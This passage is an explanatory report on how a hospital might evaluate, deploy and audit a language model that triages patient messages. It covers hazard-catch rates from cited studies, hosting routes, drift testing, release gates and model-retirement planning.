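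A request can also hang. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, 2025) found that 38% of 200 open-source systems failed to limit things like waiting time, retries or answer length. Without a time limit, a stalled request could leave a patient's message in neither queue. The hospital's software could wait 20 seconds, try once more and then pass the message to a nurse.

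### A minimum for urgent messages

The hospital also needs to set a minimum for accuracy, but overall accuracy is the wrong measure. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested several systems on 2,000 real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes. Three physicians reviewed each message, and 165 of the messages described a hazard.

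| System | Hazards caught, out of 165 | Messages flagged per 1,000 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 53 | 153 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 143 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 7 | 91% |
| Simple word-based classifier, tuned to miss few hazards | 141 | 729 | 33% |
| Marking every message routine | 0 | 0 | 92% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate of the three language models but missed 98% of the hazards. The simple classifier was the least accurate tool and caught the most hazards, but it flagged nearly three-quarters of all messages. Basu and colleagues conclude that none of the tools was accurate enough to sort these messages without a clinician.

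The result may not carry over to the hospital. These patients visited emergency departments about four times as often as the average adult on Medicaid, and the simple classifier was trained on labelled messages sent to the same network. The paper lists a temperature of zero for Claude Opus 4.7, a setting the model rejects according to Anthropic's documentation, so an auditor would want to see the original requests. Still, there were far too many misses for the hospital to assume that a leading model will be good enough.

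Suppose 100 of the hospital's 400 test messages are urgent. The hospital adds a fourth requirement that the model catch at least 95 of them. A model that catches 95 could still have a true catch rate as low as 89%, so the hospital should collect more urgent examples. Nurses also need to read the routine queue the same day so that they see any urgent messages the model missed.

### Comparing the five routes

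The table applies the auditor's five questions to each route. "Verified" means the hospital can check the answer itself, "stated" means it has to rely on what the provider reports, and "unavailable" means it normally can't get a complete answer.

| Auditor's question | Developer's own API | Developer-operated, sold through a cloud | Cloud-operated platform | Third-party host of open weights | Self-hosting |
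|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model answered? | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Verified |
| What input reached the model? | Unavailable | Unavailable | Unavailable | Unavailable | Verified |
| What did the model return, and what did the workflow then do? | Verified | Verified | Verified | Verified | Verified |
| Does the service still behave as it did when tested? | Verified | Verified | Verified | Verified | Verified |
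| Who can change or stop it? | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Verified |

On the hosted routes, the hospital can prove what text it sent and verify the answer it received, but it cannot check what the provider added or a closed model's hidden reasoning. A third-party host could change the answer to the model question from "stated" to "verified" by offering attestation that covers the weights. For self-hosting, the ratings apply only if the hospital keeps the hashes, logs and list of administrators.

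Adding up the table's ratings would be a poor way to choose a route. With two points for "verified", one for "stated" and none for "unavailable", self-hosting would get 10 and every other route 6, but self-hosting would still get 10 if the model missed most urgent messages. The four hosted routes would also look equal, although Google redirected customers of Gemini 3.7 Flash on the day it announced the change, while AWS promises six months' notice for most new models on Bedrock. Adding points for accuracy and price wouldn't help, because a low price could then make up for missed emergencies.

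The hospital should rule out every option that fails a requirement and compare only the rest on cost and convenience. Suppose a small open-weight model catches 96 of the 100 urgent messages, the hospital is allowed to use outside suppliers, and it has staff who can maintain a server. The best choice is then for the hospital to run that model on one rented chip. This would cost about $26,000 a year, compared with $5,000 for a hosted service, but it is the only option that meets the strict version of the rule on untested changes.

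The hospital shouldn't assume that repeatable answers are safe. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* tested a model on Japanese descriptions of symptoms, using settings that made its answers nearly repeatable. The model still repeatedly failed to recommend urgent action for symptoms that required it.

### Change control

Whichever route the hospital chooses, it will have to replace the model or its software at some point. It can manage each change in six steps:

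1. **Baseline.** Record the approved model ID, instructions, settings and output format, and run the reference set twice on one day.
2. **Scheduled runs.** Rerun the set every day and apply the paired drift test.
3. **Comparison.** Send the same messages to the old and new versions several times each.
4. **Release gate.** Check the results against limits that the hospital wrote down before the comparison.
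5. **Staged rollout.** Let the new version sort a small share of live messages before it sorts them all.
6. **Rollback.** Keep the old version ready, so that staff can return to it by changing one setting.

The output format belongs in the baseline because it breaks easily. If a new model answered "Urgent." with a full stop, for example, the hospital's software might not recognise the label. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), which concerns industrial equipment, argues that an update is more likely to break the format than to worsen the model's reasoning. A format fault is also easier to detect automatically.

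At the price the hospital pays for its hosted service, 400 extra requests a day would cost about $2,000 a year. At the usual 5% false-alarm rate, daily testing would produce about 18 false alarms a year. Raising an alarm only when McNemar's z reached 3 would cut that to about one a year, but the daily test would then reliably detect only falls in accuracy of about 3 to 5 points or more. The hospital could look for smaller changes by combining a month of runs.

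One run of each version isn't enough to compare them. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, sent 900 public test questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They called a question "reliably regressed" only if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test showed that chance was an unlikely explanation. To check the method, they shuffled the version labels 1,000 times. In at least 95% of the shuffles, the method found no reliable changes.

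Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average score on an instruction-following test rose by 1.9 points, but performance got reliably worse on 8.3% of the prompts. The hospital could find such losses by sending its 100 urgent messages to both versions 50 times each, which would take 10,000 requests and cost about $137. If the old version caught the message about the tight chest in all 50 runs and the new one caught it in only 30, a clinician should look at similar messages before approving the change.

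Xu and Wu also show why the hospital should separate format errors from wrong judgments. On the same test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but the gap shrank to 0.04 points when the marking ignored small differences in format. A programmer might fix format errors like these in an afternoon, whereas a model that overlooks chest pain needs different instructions or a replacement.

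If the hospital later adds another step that uses the model, such as translating messages before sorting them, it has to test both steps again. *AI Assurance* (2026) makes this point about business software, in which one request may pass through a safety check, a classification and several other uses of a model. A new version of the model could sort English messages well but translate "tight chest" badly.

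In the staged rollout, the new version might sort 5% of live messages, or 50 a day, while a nurse promptly reads all 50. If 8.2% of messages are urgent, as in the Medicaid study, two weeks would bring about 57 urgent ones, too few to measure a small change in accuracy but enough to detect a broken format or a jump in refusals.

The hospital can roll back only while someone still runs the old version. With 180 days' notice, it would have 30 days left after choosing and validating a successor. The first stage of the rollout would take 14 days, leaving 16 in which the hospital could still go back. With 60 days' notice, it would have no time to roll back.

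Many software teams switch models even later. Kim estimates that 82% of migrations away from retired models came after the shutdown date. The share was 89% for Anthropic's models, which came with 60 to 114 days' notice, and about 13% for OpenAI's Assistants API, which came with a year's notice. Only 40% of the late migrations that two coders checked were repairs to a live service, so a late change did not always mean an outage. The sample covers open-source projects rather than hospitals.

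The hospital needs a named person to watch the retirement dates, even if its software can switch between models. Projects that already had such software needed fairly small changes to migrate, but 70% of them still migrated late, about the same share as projects without it.

### Evidence for release gates

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a way to decide whether an update is acceptable. The deployer first writes a "production contract", a list of measurable rules for the model's behaviour. This is an internal document, not an agreement with the provider. The deployer then groups its tests by risk and sets a separate limit for each group. If an update fails in any group, a person reviews it, whatever its average score.

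For the hospital, the limits might look like this:

| Group of tests | Limit for release |
|---|---|
| 100 urgent messages | At least 95 caught |
| 20 obvious emergencies | All marked urgent in every run |
| 300 routine messages | No more than 60 marked urgent |
| Output format | Every answer without a valid label goes to a nurse |
| Messages likely to trigger a safety filter | Every blocked message goes to a nurse |

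The limit on routine messages matters because a model could catch every emergency by marking everything urgent, which would leave the nurses with one long queue again.

The evidence for the proposal is thin. Chishti and colleagues gave 25 programming tasks to seven Claude models through Anthropic's chat website and ran each task three to five times. Output for tasks that required a strict data format varied more between models than output for database and login functions. One database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test on one day and failed a test the next. They suggest that Anthropic may have made an unannounced change, but with so few runs and no control over the settings, chance could also explain the failure.

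They call the work exploratory and admit they chose their limits by intuition. They did not test whether a gate prevents harm in a working service. A gate also can't block a change made behind an existing model ID, because the changed service is already sorting messages when the test fails. The hospital would then have to switch to nurses or to its backup.

Microsoft gives similar advice for its own platform. Nagvekar (2026), in *Model Upgrade and Migration Strategy for Microsoft Foundry*, divides applications into three tiers:

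| Tier | Kind of application | Recommended upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High-risk or regulated | By hand, after explicit approval |
| 2 | Important | Automatic when the current version expires |
| 3 | Low-risk | Automatic when a new default appears |

The triage service belongs in tier 1. The advice for tier 2 is risky because an important application could move to an untested model on the day its old one retires. Nagvekar recommends starting tests as soon as Microsoft marks a model as "Legacy" or "Deprecated", which would reduce that risk.

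The post also warns that the old and new versions may not be available in the same region at once. A hospital that has to keep its data in one region could then neither compare them there nor roll back. The post reports no results from customers who followed its advice. Its sample code for a release gate scores two answers already written into the test file and doesn't generate any with the new model, so a programmer who copied it unchanged could approve a model without testing it.

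### Events that trigger a new audit

A fixed annual audit would miss most of these changes. The hospital should list the events that require a new audit and how it would notice each one.

| Event | How the hospital notices | What it checks again |
|---|---|---|
| A new model ID, requested or returned | The software compares every ID with the approved list | The full validation |
| A notice of retirement, redirection or another change | A named person reads the provider's emails and change pages | The affected tests, and whether enough time remains to validate a successor |
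| A failed reference-set test that fails again the same day | The daily run | Its own settings first, then all groups of tests |
| A changed safety filter | A provider notice or a rise in blocked messages | The reference set and the extra messages about overdoses, poisonings, infections and self-harm |
| A changed contract term or usage policy | A weekly comparison with saved copies | Permission for medical use, data retention, logging and exit |
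| A new group of patients or new hospital instructions | The hospital's own change records | The reference set, with new examples |

The weekly comparison should cover usage policies as well as the main agreement. An undated version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* makes these policies part of the contract. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* requires Bedrock customers who use Claude to follow Anthropic's usage policy. According to the law firm Baker Donelson's *Artificial Intelligence as a Litigation Multiplier*, AI providers often reserve the right to change such policies with little notice, and a change can lead to audit findings.

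Only some changes by the provider call for another 120 days of work. A shorter retention period wouldn't affect how the model sorts messages, so the hospital could check its own log without rerunning the accuracy tests. A new model ID requires the full validation even if the provider describes the update as minor.

### If the task needs the strongest closed model

Suppose the best open-weight model catches only 80 of the 100 urgent messages, while a closed model catches 95. The open model fails a requirement, so self-hosting it is no longer an option. The hospital should choose a cloud-operated platform that promises six months' notice and doesn't replace models automatically. Bedrock offers this for most models it has launched since September 2026, but the hospital has to check the page for the model it wants.

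The strongest argument for this choice is that accuracy prevents harm, while good records mainly help explain it afterwards. If 82 of each day's 1,000 messages are urgent, the open model would miss about 16 a day and the closed model about 4. With the open model, there would be better evidence about why messages were missed, but about 12 more patients a day would wait too long.

To use the closed model, the hospital would have to accept the weaker rule on untested changes, run its reference set every day and keep a validated backup from another developer. It would also have to show that the closed model performs better on the hospital's own messages. In the Medicaid study, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each caught fewer than a third of the hazards.

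### If data may not leave the hospital

If a rule forbids sending patients' messages outside the hospital, the hospital can't use any hosted option, however good the contract. It would have to run the model on a machine in its own building, because even a rented server would break the rule.

*Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that a modest machine can do useful work. The study used a hospital server with no internet connection and a single graphics chip with 40 gigabytes of memory. Its models read messages from two patients, along with details from their medical records, and chose the more urgent message. On real messages, further training raised the accuracy of MedGemma-27B, an open-weight medical model, from 68% to 77%, and that of an 8-billion-weight model from 68% to 74%.

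These models were much better at telling an emergency from a minor complaint (92%) than at separating messages of similar urgency (72% or less). The researchers used a language model to work out most of the reference answers from clinicians' replies, so some of those answers may be wrong.

Ranking also needs far more computation than sorting into two queues. The researchers compared every pair of messages in an inbox of about 30, in both orders, which takes about 870 model runs. Comparing a thousand messages this way would take almost a million runs, so the hospital would need to rank small batches or keep its two labels.

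The case for a local model is strongest here because the messages never reach a supplier that could leak or retain them. The drawback is that the hospital can't find out how much accuracy it gives up. Gatto and colleagues couldn't test closed models on their isolated server, and the hospital couldn't either unless a developer installed one there.

Artificial messages could help with training. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that a small model inside an institution can produce enough of them to train a competent triage model, though that model was tested only on artificial messages. The final test should use real messages, because when Basu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 similar labelled examples to consult, it caught every hazard in scenarios written by physicians but only 22% of those in real patients' messages.

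### If the hospital has no staff to run models

A self-hosted model would still score best in the comparison, but the hospital would have nobody to install security fixes or restart the server at night. In that case, the hospital should pay a host to run the same open-weight model on reserved capacity, with at least 180 days' notice and a fixed version in the order form. It should avoid shared services that promise only two or three weeks' notice. An intermediary may promise even less. OpenRouter's terms, as ConductAtlas archived them in October 2026, don't guarantee that models will be available.

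This arrangement lets the hospital rely on the host's engineers without tying it to one company. If the host went out of business, the hospital could take its stored copy of the weights to another host and repeat its tests there. With a closed model, it would have to find another host approved by the developer or validate a different model. Reserved capacity may cost as much as renting a chip directly. The hospital would also again have to trust the host about which model answered and who can change it, unless the host offered attestation.

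The hospital would still need someone to read the provider's notices, run the reference set and check the log. A software company could do this under contract, as long as the hospital keeps the test messages and the results. If the hospital can't arrange even that, it shouldn't launch the service, and nurses should go on sorting the messages themselves.
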